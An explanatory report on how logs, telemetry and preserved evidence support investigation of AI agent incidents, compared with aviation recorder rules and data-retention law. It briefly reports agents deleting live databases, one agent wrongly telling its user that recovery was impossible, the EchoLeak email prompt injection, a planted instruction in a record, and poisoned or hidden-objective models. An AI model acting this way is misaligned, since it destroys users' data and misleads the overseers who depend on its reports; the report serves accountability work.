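# Logging, telemetry and evidence preservation for AI incident investigation

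## What an investigator needs from an AI system's records

When an AI system causes harm, an investigator has to work out what it did and why. The investigator may be an engineer at the company that ran the system, the firm that built it, a regulator or a court. All of them depend on what the system recorded while it ran and what its operators kept. A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system produces as it runs. Telemetry consists of measurements and events that a running system automatically sends to storage, such as a monitoring service. Evidence preservation means keeping such material complete and unaltered until an inquiry ends. Operators of conventional computer systems have done all this for decades. It is harder with AI systems, mainly because their behaviour depends on all the input they have just processed and because many now act for hours without a person watching.

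In an invented case, a garden tool retailer runs an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or a database. One Thursday evening an employee asks it to "tidy up the customer database before the spring mailing" and goes home. By morning the agent has merged several thousand duplicate entries, as the employee wanted, but has also deleted the records of 40,000 live customers. A sales clerk notices when a regular buyer's account is missing. The agent's model comes from an outside developer, the organisation that builds and supplies a model or AI system. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

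An agent's explanation of what it did is a poor substitute for a record, because the explanation is another output and can be wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, concerns a software firm that lost its live data and had a 30-hour outage. The firm's founder later asked the agent to explain itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Fortune (2025) reported that after an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database, it told its user that a rollback would not work, but the user then recovered the data by hand.

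The model in the retailer's agent reaches the database only through a scaffold, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and passes on its outputs. The context is all the text and other input the model receives when it produces one output. Here it includes the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and any rows returned by earlier queries. The model writes a query, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the next context, and the loop repeats a few hundred times overnight. The trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and outputs in one run. The configuration is the model version, system prompt, sampling settings (which control how random the outputs are), tools and permissions in force at a given moment.

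| What the investigator asks | Where the answer lies | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the employee ask for? | The prompt and earlier messages in the session | Retailer, and for a time the developer |
| What else had the model read when it chose to delete? | The full context at that step | Retailer, if the scaffold saved it |
| Which commands ran, and what came back? | Tool calls with their arguments and results | Retailer |
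| What plan preceded the deletion? | The model's reasoning text | Developer, and the retailer if the developer passes it on |
| Did a check block the deletion, or a person approve it? | Scaffold logs and approval records | Retailer |
| Who gave the agent the right to delete live records? | Permissions in the configuration, and the decision behind them | Retailer |
| Had anything changed since the last good run? | Change logs for the model and the scaffold | Developer and retailer |
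| Which customers are gone? | The database server's log and the backups | Retailer or its hosting firm |

Some of what an investigator needs to know depends on people more than on software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) asks companies to preserve organisational context as well as technical context: design changes after launch, documented safeguards, and how somebody approved a risk. It also gives a reason not to rely on telemetry alone, citing a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

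Most of these records are also kept for only a limited time. A retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before routinely deleting it. If the developer's retention period is thirty days and an aggrieved customer comes forward on day forty-five, the developer has already deleted its copy of the session. Under zero data retention, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions. Once the retailer expects a lawsuit or an official inquiry, it may come under a preservation duty, a legal duty to stop deleting relevant records. From then on it also needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it. A tamper-evident log, which lets an examiner detect later changes or deletions, makes that history easier to believe.

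### From records to causes

An investigator also needs to know why the agent acted as it did. Later work on agent incidents often draws on the scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The paper takes its approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip, and it sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

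System factors are properties that an agent keeps between uses, namely its training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion and include the wording of the task and the tools and information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are the failures closest to the harm. An agent may overlook an input (observation), misread its significance (understanding), choose a poor course of action (decision-making) or carry out a sound choice incorrectly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes observable behaviour here and does not imply a human-like mind.

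Suppose that a migration last year blanked the "last order" column for the retailer's oldest customers, and the agent took a blank to mean that the person had never bought anything. That is an error of understanding. Two contextual factors also contributed, the vague word "tidy" and an account with permission to delete live data. There may be an underlying system factor too. Perhaps the scaffold truncates long table descriptions, so the note explaining the blanks never reached the model. Each cause needs a different repair, and the retailer cannot make all of them itself.

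Ezell and colleagues group the evidence into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. The second category ranges from change logs to the ability to query the same model version. Tool information covers each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before and after the agent used it.

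They match user prompts and outside material such as web pages only to contextual factors, and scaffold logs and change logs only to system factors. Among the activity logs, only the model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and the metadata showing when these occurred help to identify cognitive errors. A retailer that saved every prompt and discarded the outputs could describe the circumstances of the deletion in detail, but would have little evidence about the mistake itself. Reasoning text is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

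Even full records may not reveal the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had its own training records, but it could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem.

The EchoLeak case, which Ezell and colleagues analyze, shows what outsiders cannot learn without such records. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the model reveal private information without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Outsiders can tell from the public advisories that the scaffold failed to filter the malicious input and failed to stop the harmful output, but not how the filter worked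 or what kinds of email would have got through it. They also cannot tell whether the model failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A patch for one of these defects might leave the other in place.

To settle the matter, investigators would need the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning text and the change log for the patch. The analysis relies only on public information, so it identifies which records are missing but does not show that they would have been enough.

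### Why a server log falls short

The retailer's database server already keeps a log, and most companies would check it first. It would show that at 02:14 the agent's account ran a delete command, which successfully removed 40,000 rows. That record is accurate, and the server worked correctly, since the account had permission and the command was well formed. But the log doesn't show how the agent got from "tidy up" to that command. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes this as the difference between a request path, which conventional tracing follows from service to service, and a decision path.

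In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on security incidents that draws on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to how agents work. An event in a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output, but an agent incident unfolds across reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and changes in the surroundings, and the context that misdirected the agent may not outlast the run. For example, a prankster might type an instruction into the notes field of a customer record, and the agent might obey it and then delete that record with the rest. Unless a backup included the note, the instruction would survive only in a saved copy of the agent's context.

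Logging made for agents can fail as well. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the actions a log covers from the actions an investigator can recover from it. If a log records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, it covers the call, but an investigator cannot recover what the agent requested or received. A single field missing throughout a log can make a question impossible to answer, however many events the log holds. Logs often omit authorisation. For example, a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which request authorised the recipient (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). In the retailer's case, the equivalent question is whether "tidy up" ever authorised deletion. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) treat comparing what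 the agent did with what the user requested, knew or intended as central to an investigation. They found the richest material in the session transcripts, which held conversation, reasoning and tool calls together.

### What an investigator can reach

The conclusions an investigator can draw about an incident can depend on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Grey-box access covers the deployer's logs, prompts, tool records and settings, but not the weights. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside.

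In the database case, a regulator might begin with only transcripts. If complete, they show what the agent received and did, but testing an explanation requires at least an interface for querying the model. An investigator who suspects the prankster's note could then attempt a replay, running the system again from recorded inputs and configuration, once with the note and once without, to see whether it behaves the same way. This is possible only while the developer still offers the same model version, and a single repetition is weak evidence because a model may respond differently to identical input. The developer's staff can also compare the weights with those of the previous version, examine the model's internal activity and look for training examples behind the behaviour, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications, not automatic proof, of cause.

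The paper's example is an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer attributes the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence, and the firm that deployed the assistant reaches medium confidence from its logs. The regulator finds that the developer has since updated the model, and reaches low confidence. The paper assigns these confidence levels by argument, without measuring them.

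Some measurements are available from the related field of auditing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an interface did not. In the paper's own experiments, access mattered less than data and computing power for estimating bias, but it was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. That test used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so it is only suggestive for large models. Still, an investigator who relies on a company's account of its own outputs faces the same problem.

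An investigator's actual access rarely fits one category. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days working inside OpenAI to study how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers still could not query the main model involved.

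Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point to a mismatch between how long evidence lasts and who can get it. The assembled context usually disappears when the request ends, unless someone has arranged to save it. Weights and training data last, but they stay with the developer. The retailer, which suffered the loss, therefore depends on logging choices it made months earlier and on another company's cooperation.

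### Three positions on how much to keep

One proposal is a law requiring agents that can do serious damage to carry a recorder, like an aircraft's, and specifying what it must capture, so that the evidence no longer depends on a company's foresight or goodwill. Others favour rapid deletion to protect the people in the records. The contexts that might explain the retailer's loss also contain its customers' names, addresses and purchases, and once these are deleted, nobody can steal or demand them. A third group would let each company choose what to keep. They argue that a firm knows its own risks and costs better than a legislator does, and that a system for drafting adverts does not need the same records as one that moves money.

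The disagreement turns on five questions:

- What must a record capture before an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions, and does that include everything the agent read?
- Can engineers reproduce a failure from its records? If they often cannot, a recorder is worth less than its advocates hope.
- Can outsiders trust a log that the company under investigation wrote and stored?
- Can companies keep detailed records without exposing users? The stronger the protection, the weaker the argument for deleting early.
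- What should the law compel: routine logging, preservation once somebody expects a claim, disclosure to investigators, or some combination of these?

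## The case for a mandatory recorder, as in aircraft

Supporters of a mandatory recorder for AI take aviation as their model. An airliner carries two recorders, commonly called "black boxes". The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude and airspeed, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, radio traffic and other cockpit sounds. The rules for these devices took some seventy years to reach their present form, and many of them followed investigations that were hampered by a lack of data.

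### How recorders became compulsory

US regulators first drafted a recorder rule in the early 1940s, after a series of airline crashes. They withdrew it in 1944 because no suitable device existed, then issued a second rule in 1947 and withdrew it a year later for the same reason. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history by a recorder specialist at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), dates the first practical crash-protected recorder to 1953. A third rule, issued in 1957, lasted and gave airlines until July 1958 to fit a data recorder to every aircraft over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet.

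The cockpit voice recorder owes much to David Warren, a research scientist in Melbourne who helped to investigate the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, in the mid-1950s. Warren had recently seen a miniature sound recorder at a trade fair and realised how useful a recording of a flight's last minutes would have been. According to *David Warren*, a page by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, his written proposal attracted little interest, so he built a demonstration model in his own time. It held up to four hours of speech as well as instrument readings. British officials welcomed it in 1958, but it still lacked support in Australia. After an airliner crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in 1960, the judge leading the inquiry urged the government to put recorders in all airliners. Australia became the first country to make voice recording compulsory. The US Federal Aviation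 Administration (FAA) required it on turbine-powered airliners from July 1966.

For three decades after the 1957 rule, US investigators kept asking for better recorders. According to Grossi, the FAA repeatedly refused, mainly because of cost.

### What the data recorder stores

The 1957 rule required recorders to plot altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. In the early machines, a stylus scratched each measurement onto metal foil that moved six inches an hour, so a whole accident might take up a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. Foil recorders also broke down. FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the rule that replaced them with digital ones, reports a review of accident and incident files from 1983 to early 1986. Airlines had obeyed the law by carrying recorders, but 37 of those recorders, or 48 per cent, had at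 least one measurement that was already malfunctioning before the event.

The list of compulsory measurements, or parameters, grew to 28 for airliners built after October 1991 and to 88 for those built after August 2002. It now covers engine thrust, warnings, the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movement of the wing and tail surfaces. US rules set a range, an accuracy and a sampling rate for each parameter. *Appendix B to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires recorders to take altitude, airspeed and heading once a second, but vertical acceleration eight times, because a jolt can start and end between readings a second apart. A later specification, *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012), requires the timing of all the data to match to within one second, which lets investigators compare a pilot's pedal inputs with the rudder's response.

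Two crashes explain much of the growth in what recorders must capture. A Boeing 737 went out of control near Colorado Springs in 1991 and another near Pittsburgh in 1994. The NTSB found that neither aircraft's data recorder had captured the needed information about the aircraft's motion and its control surfaces. The Colorado Springs recorder stored altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and whether a pilot was transmitting by radio. That crash killed all 25 people on board, and the NTSB's 1992 report gave no probable cause. The FAA's 1997 rule, which introduced the 88 parameters, made airlines record control inputs and surface positions.

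Crash protection improved in the same way. The first standard required recorders to survive a shock of 100 g (a hundred times the force of gravity) and a flame of 1,100 °C for half an hour. Manufacturers put early models in the cockpit or the wheel well, where impact and fire wrecked many, so the FAA moved recorders to the tail and raised the shock test to 1,000 g. By 2006 the figure was 3,400 g, and recorders also had to withstand thirty days in sea water. Magnetic tape had proved vulnerable to long, slower fires that the original test did not cover, so recorders had to survive ten hours in an oven at 260 °C as well.

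### One cause found, one recording cut short

In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand. Fire destroyed the data recorder's tape, but the voice recorder survived and had captured the crew discussing a problem with a thrust reverser, the device that turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Investigators then took the memory chips out of the damaged engine control units, mounted them on a laboratory unit at the manufacturer's plant and downloaded the fault messages. The left engine's chip held altitude, airspeed and thrust, as well as details of the faulty reverser, which had deployed without a command. Grossi uses the case to show the value of such chips, which no rule required anyone to protect against a crash. The case only partly supports a mandate, because investigators learned where to look from the compulsory voice recorder but had to get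 the figures lost from the compulsory data recorder from equipment installed for other reasons.

After the crew of Swissair flight 111 reported smoke in September 1998, both recorders lost electrical power and stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. US and Canadian investigators asked for a backup power supply that would keep a voice recorder running for ten minutes. The FAA agreed within weeks and promised a draft rule by the end of that summer, but did not publish one until February 2005.

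### From thirty minutes to twenty-five hours

Once a voice recorder's memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. In the 1960s, it held 30 minutes. That works for a crash, which cuts the power and so preserves the last half hour. It works much less well when everybody survives, because the recorder keeps running while the aircraft taxis, parks and perhaps takes off again. The FAA raised the minimum to two hours in 2008, but investigators kept losing recordings.

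In July 2017, controllers at San Francisco cleared an Air Canada Airbus to land on a runway, but the crew lined up with a parallel taxiway. Four airliners were standing on it, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The Airbus descended to about 100 feet and passed over two of them before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers understood how close the planes had come, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach, so investigators had no direct evidence of what the pilots believed they were looking at.

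The NTSB recommended a 25-hour audio loop the following year, matching the capacity data recorders had had since the 1970s. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2024) counted 33 other events with overwritten audio before that recommendation and at least 14 more investigations hampered since, including those of seven serious runway incursions in 2023.

The newest case on the list was Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which lost a panel from its fuselage in flight on 5 January 2024 and landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder was undamaged, but the audio the NTSB extracted began about an hour and twenty minutes after the panel blew out. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after such an event. This crew did not, and the recorder had overwritten the earlier audio by the time a mechanic arrived. The flight data recorder still held the whole flight,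 but evidence about the people involved was lost, including why the pilots had struggled to communicate with the cabin crew and air traffic control. The FAA has since issued a safety alert advising airlines to cut the voice recorder's power after a reportable event (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

The longer recording loop is now required by law, in stages. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) gives the international and European dates below, and its August 2026 notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the American ones.

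| Where | Which aircraft | 25 hours required |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard | Commercial transport over 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |
| European Union | Over 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |
| United States | Airline service, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| United States | Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
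| United States | Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| United States | Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

The last row comes from a 2024 act of Congress. The FAA had declined to include existing aircraft in its own rule. It estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one in a new aircraft, or $6.6 million a year in total, and that equipping about 23,000 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million. The NTSB thought its recommendation covered only about 13,500 existing aircraft. By either count, designing in recording capacity is far cheaper than adding it later. The FAA argues for the benefit indirectly, saying that fuller recordings may lead to better recommendations, which may prevent accidents.

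### Who may listen

After a serious US accident, the recorder usually goes to the NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. When a Learjet crashed in Florida on 1 November 2026, killing all nine people aboard, investigators recovered the voice recorder and sent it to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, according to Aero Crew News' *NTSB Recovers Cockpit Voice Recorder from Fatal Florida Learjet Crash* (2026). The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains that a committee listens to the recording and writes a transcript. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The companies with the most at stake therefore hear the recording alongside the other parties, while a public body holds it.

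The U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit audio to the public, but the Board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. The Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* bars parties to a lawsuit from obtaining the recording through discovery, though a judge can make an exception after reviewing the material in private. FAA regulations bar the agency from using a recording to fine a pilot or act against a pilot's licence. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standard on accident investigation, reserves cockpit recordings for safety investigations unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

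Pilots doubt that these protections hold. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recordings, the pilots' union at the cargo airline Atlas Air objected that longer recordings "would significantly infringe upon the privacy rights of pilots" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2024). Thirty-seven of the 114 submissions to the FAA raised privacy. Some pilots feared that crews would censor themselves, which is dangerous because cockpit safety depends on people speaking up. Others pointed out that a 25-hour loop includes earlier flights unrelated to the accident. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

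The FAA replied that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings it holds, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It also conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with the audio once the recorder is returned, which is what matters to a pilot worried about an employer.

### Black boxes for robots and cars

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". As *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) summarises it, the device would store all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision", decide who was accountable and recommend a repair. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020)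 extends the proposal to all robots. Because every robot senses its surroundings, makes some internal decision and sends commands to its motors, the paper proposes recording the inputs, the commands and the relevant internal status in between.

That carries over to software agents fairly well. For the retailer's agent, the inputs are the context, the commands are the tool calls, and the reasoning text is the nearest thing to an internal state. The best argument for making recorders mandatory is that a company has little reason to pay to keep records that may be used as evidence against it.

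The promise to discover "exactly why" does not carry over to language models. An ethical governor is a separate component that applies explicit rules, so its recorded states can serve as an explanation. A language model has no such component, and its reasoning text is not a reliable substitute. A recorder of this kind would show what the model received and did, but investigators would have to infer why.

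Proponents have started to write specifications. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) proposed an open standard for a device or software module that securely records a social robot's sensor readings, motor activity and control decisions, presenting it as a first draft for others to correct. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of reusable designs from Australia's science agency CSIRO, describes a black box for AI systems in general. It would run continuously and record the behaviour of both the system and its operator, and the effects, with the time and place of each. According to the catalogue, choosing what to measure is hard.

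Many cars already have an event data recorder, which keeps as little as 30 seconds of data around a crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a second data store for automated driving. This store logs events such as the system switching on or off and its requests for the driver to take over. China has its own mandatory standard for such stores. These rules show that lawmakers can agree on a list of events to record even for machines that run on learned models. The list is short, however, and mainly useful for establishing who was driving. It would seldom explain why the car failed to detect a lorry. A recorder also does not guarantee that the injured party gets the data, as the dispute over missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla illustrates.

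### How far the analogy holds

An AI recorder has no agreed list of parameters. Every airliner has an altitude and a heading, but AI agents do tasks as different as editing databases and booking hotels. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that researchers had yet to settle what a robot's recorder should store, how often and for how long. Winfield and colleagues propose publishing a list and revising it. Aviation history supports this approach, since US regulators began with four measurements and added more as crashes showed what was missing. But it took them about forty years to reach 88, and AI systems change within months. Updating an agent's log is easier, however, because a company can add a field without the downtime needed to refit an aircraft.

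The comparison also works better with the cockpit voice recorder than with the flight data recorder. The voice recorder captures whatever is audible in the cockpit rather than a preset list of measurements, and investigators value it because it reveals what the crew knew and intended. An agent's context and reasoning text are similarly open-ended, and just as intrusive to keep.

A mandate would also be harder to enforce for AI agents than for aircraft because there are so many operators. Aviation authorities register every aircraft and certify each design before it carries passengers, whereas almost any firm can connect a model to its database in an afternoon without an inspector looking at the scaffold. A law could limit the problem by setting thresholds, as aviation does for weight, seats and type of operation. For agents, the natural threshold is what they have permission to do. A rule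 for agents that can move money, control machinery or delete live records would cover the retailer's agent but not one that drafts adverts. The EU's AI Act already ties its logging articles to a category of high-risk systems. Enforcement would still be weaker than in aviation, since a regulator might not learn that a small deployer had no recorder until after the harm had occurred.

AI also lacks an established public investigator with the NTSB's standing. The outside researchers who spent six days inside OpenAI in 2026 had only the access that the company gave them. Legislators could create a public investigator, which could also compare incidents across companies. The two 737 crashes happened three and a half years apart to different airlines, but one agency had the files on both and could see that the same measurements were missing. Separate companies that each investigate their own agents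 will find such patterns more slowly, if at all. A public investigator would also have to deal with the risk that a company alters or deletes the logs it stores. An aircraft recorder's steel case protects it from fire, but guarding logs against the company that holds them requires cryptographic protection and outside custody.

Copying only the legal protection for recordings could do harm, even though it looks like the easiest part to copy because it requires only a statute. Crash victims' families can manage without the cockpit audio partly because a public agency has listened to it and published the relevant words. If a law shielded agents' logs from lawsuits before any such agency existed, the injured customer would get neither the record nor an independent account of it. The people recorded also differ. Pilots know the microphone is there and have a union with a seat on the committee,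 while the retailer's 40,000 customers may not know that an agent ever read their addresses.

The aircraft model fits AI agents least well in how long it keeps data. *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes a loop like an aircraft's, with new data replacing old. In aviation a loop works best when a crash stops the recorder. In the Air Canada and Alaska cases nothing stopped it, and the recordings were overwritten. Most harm done by agents will resemble those cases, because the agent keeps running and nobody may notice the harm for weeks. A 25-hour loop would have preserved the evidence for the retailer, whose clerk spotted a missing account the next morning, but not for the customer who complains on day 45. Air traffic control radio may be a better precedent. According to Grossi, the FAA keeps those recordings for 30 days and then records over them unless somebody sets one aside after an accident.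 Even 30 days is too short for some cases, and each extension gives up some of the privacy that made the cockpit microphone tolerable, since nearly every flight lands safely and its recording is erased without anyone having heard it.

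## The case for deleting conversations quickly

Supporters of quick deletion argue that stored conversations are a danger to the people who wrote them, so companies should not keep them for long on the chance that an investigator will want a small part of them. A cockpit microphone records pilots only at work, but people also use chatbots at home, and ask them about a lump they have found, a divorce they are considering or a debt they have hidden from their family.

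OpenAI (2025) put much of this case to a federal court in New York in a 3 June filing opposing an order to keep its users' chats. It said that people enter household finances, wedding vows and questions about a relative's illness, and that businesses enter trade secrets and legally privileged material. OpenAI had its own reasons to resist the order, but its description of what the logs contain is hard to dispute. More than a billion people a week use its models, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

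Stored conversations can be stolen. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Courts can also order a company to hand over conversations it still has, and US law doesn't generally protect conversations with a chatbot the way it protects a client's conversations with a lawyer.

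The company itself may find new uses for what it keeps, such as training models. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside firms review millions of conversations without consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms warning that it might disclose her prompts to third parties.

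Recording conversations may also change what people ask. OpenAI told the court that users speak more freely when they control what it keeps, but it supported this with a sworn statement and no measurements. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found firmer evidence on Wikipedia, where views of terrorism-related articles fell after the 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Someone who decides not to ask about an overdose or a violent partner may go without help, and this harm would not appear in any log.

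### The principles in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, imposes legal duties that address these worries. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose, not just because it might be useful one day, and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. If the retailer logs its agent's contexts to investigate faults, it cannot later search them for sales leads.

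Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. This conflicts with an investigator's wish for the agent's full context. The retailer would have to show why a fault investigation needs its customers' addresses and not just the query and the number of rows it returned.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle bars a company from keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so each company has to choose one and justify it. Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. People also have a right to erasure, so they can demand deletion when, for example, a company no longer needs their data or they withdraw the consent the company relied on. A company can refuse if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims.

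The principles rule out keeping everything about everyone indefinitely, but they don't forbid incident logs. A company has a respectable case for keeping such logs if it names investigation as a purpose, limits the fields it stores and sets a deletion date. A statute that required logging would strengthen that case.

### What the companies keep

Retention periods vary more than the phrase "deleted within 30 days" suggests. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), by OpenAI's chief operating officer, lists the company's periods by product. The table adds the consumer terms that Anthropic and Google published in 2025 for their chatbots, Claude and Gemini.

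| Service | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days after deletion |
| OpenAI's API (its interface for software developers) | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store content for longer if the customer uses them |
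| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | No logging of inputs or outputs |
| Claude, consumer accounts | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Gemini, consumer accounts | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to 72 hours with activity saving off; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |

OpenAI's consumer service deletes conversations quickly only if users choose to delete them. The thirty-day period starts when a user deletes a chat, so someone who never deletes anything leaves years of conversations on OpenAI's servers. By June 2025, OpenAI was holding tens of billions of conversations. Anthropic's terms also show how a second use lengthens storage, since Anthropic keeps conversations for years if it can use them to train models.

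Zero data retention comes closest to what privacy advocates want, but it has exceptions. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI still kept images that its scanner flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for human review. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers and reserved the right to keep content where the law required it or to combat misuse. If the retailer had chosen zero data retention, an investigator would normally have only the retailer's own logs to work from.

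### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar suits. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who would otherwise pay to read them. Users' conversations became evidence because of the second allegation.

OpenAI told the Times's lawyers about its deletion practices in February 2024. According to OpenAI's June 2025 filing, the lawyers did not object until that December, when they demanded that it keep all output logs. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and whether any law prevented this. OpenAI pointed to users' wishes and to privacy laws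 around the world.

The plaintiffs tried again in May, with a letter suggesting that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI had still not indicated that it would set the data aside without a court order. OpenAI complained that she had ruled the day after the plaintiffs filed their letter, before it could answer accusations it called false.

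The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, as well as API customers, except those with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

The dispute over relevance was about sampling. Nobody could read tens of billions of conversations, so both sides expected to sample those OpenAI had kept and estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles. The estimate would be reliable if the deleted conversations resembled the ones OpenAI kept. In her *Order* of 16 May, Wang (2025) doubted that they did. She imagined a user who had found a way around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete all their searches.

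Suppose, for illustration, that users delete a tenth of all conversations, and that 6 in every 100,000 retained conversations reproduce an article, compared with 30 in every 100,000 deleted ones. The overall rate is then 8.4 per 100,000, so a sample of retained conversations would understate the copying by more than a quarter. If the two rates were equal, deletion would not bias the estimate. The plaintiffs could not show that the rates differed without seeing deleted conversations, which OpenAI was erasing on schedule.

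OpenAI replied that this was speculation, because the plaintiffs had produced no evidence that ordinary users obtained articles from ChatGPT, let alone that they then deleted the conversations to hide it. It also argued that the burden was disproportionate to any benefit. Compliance would take substantial engineering work and break its promises to hundreds of millions of people, while the plaintiffs had in effect conceded that at least 99.994 per cent of the data had no bearing on their claims. Its best point was that the order also covered API logs, which Wang's hypothetical reader could not have skewed, because they expire after thirty days whatever they contain and customers cannot delete individual entries.

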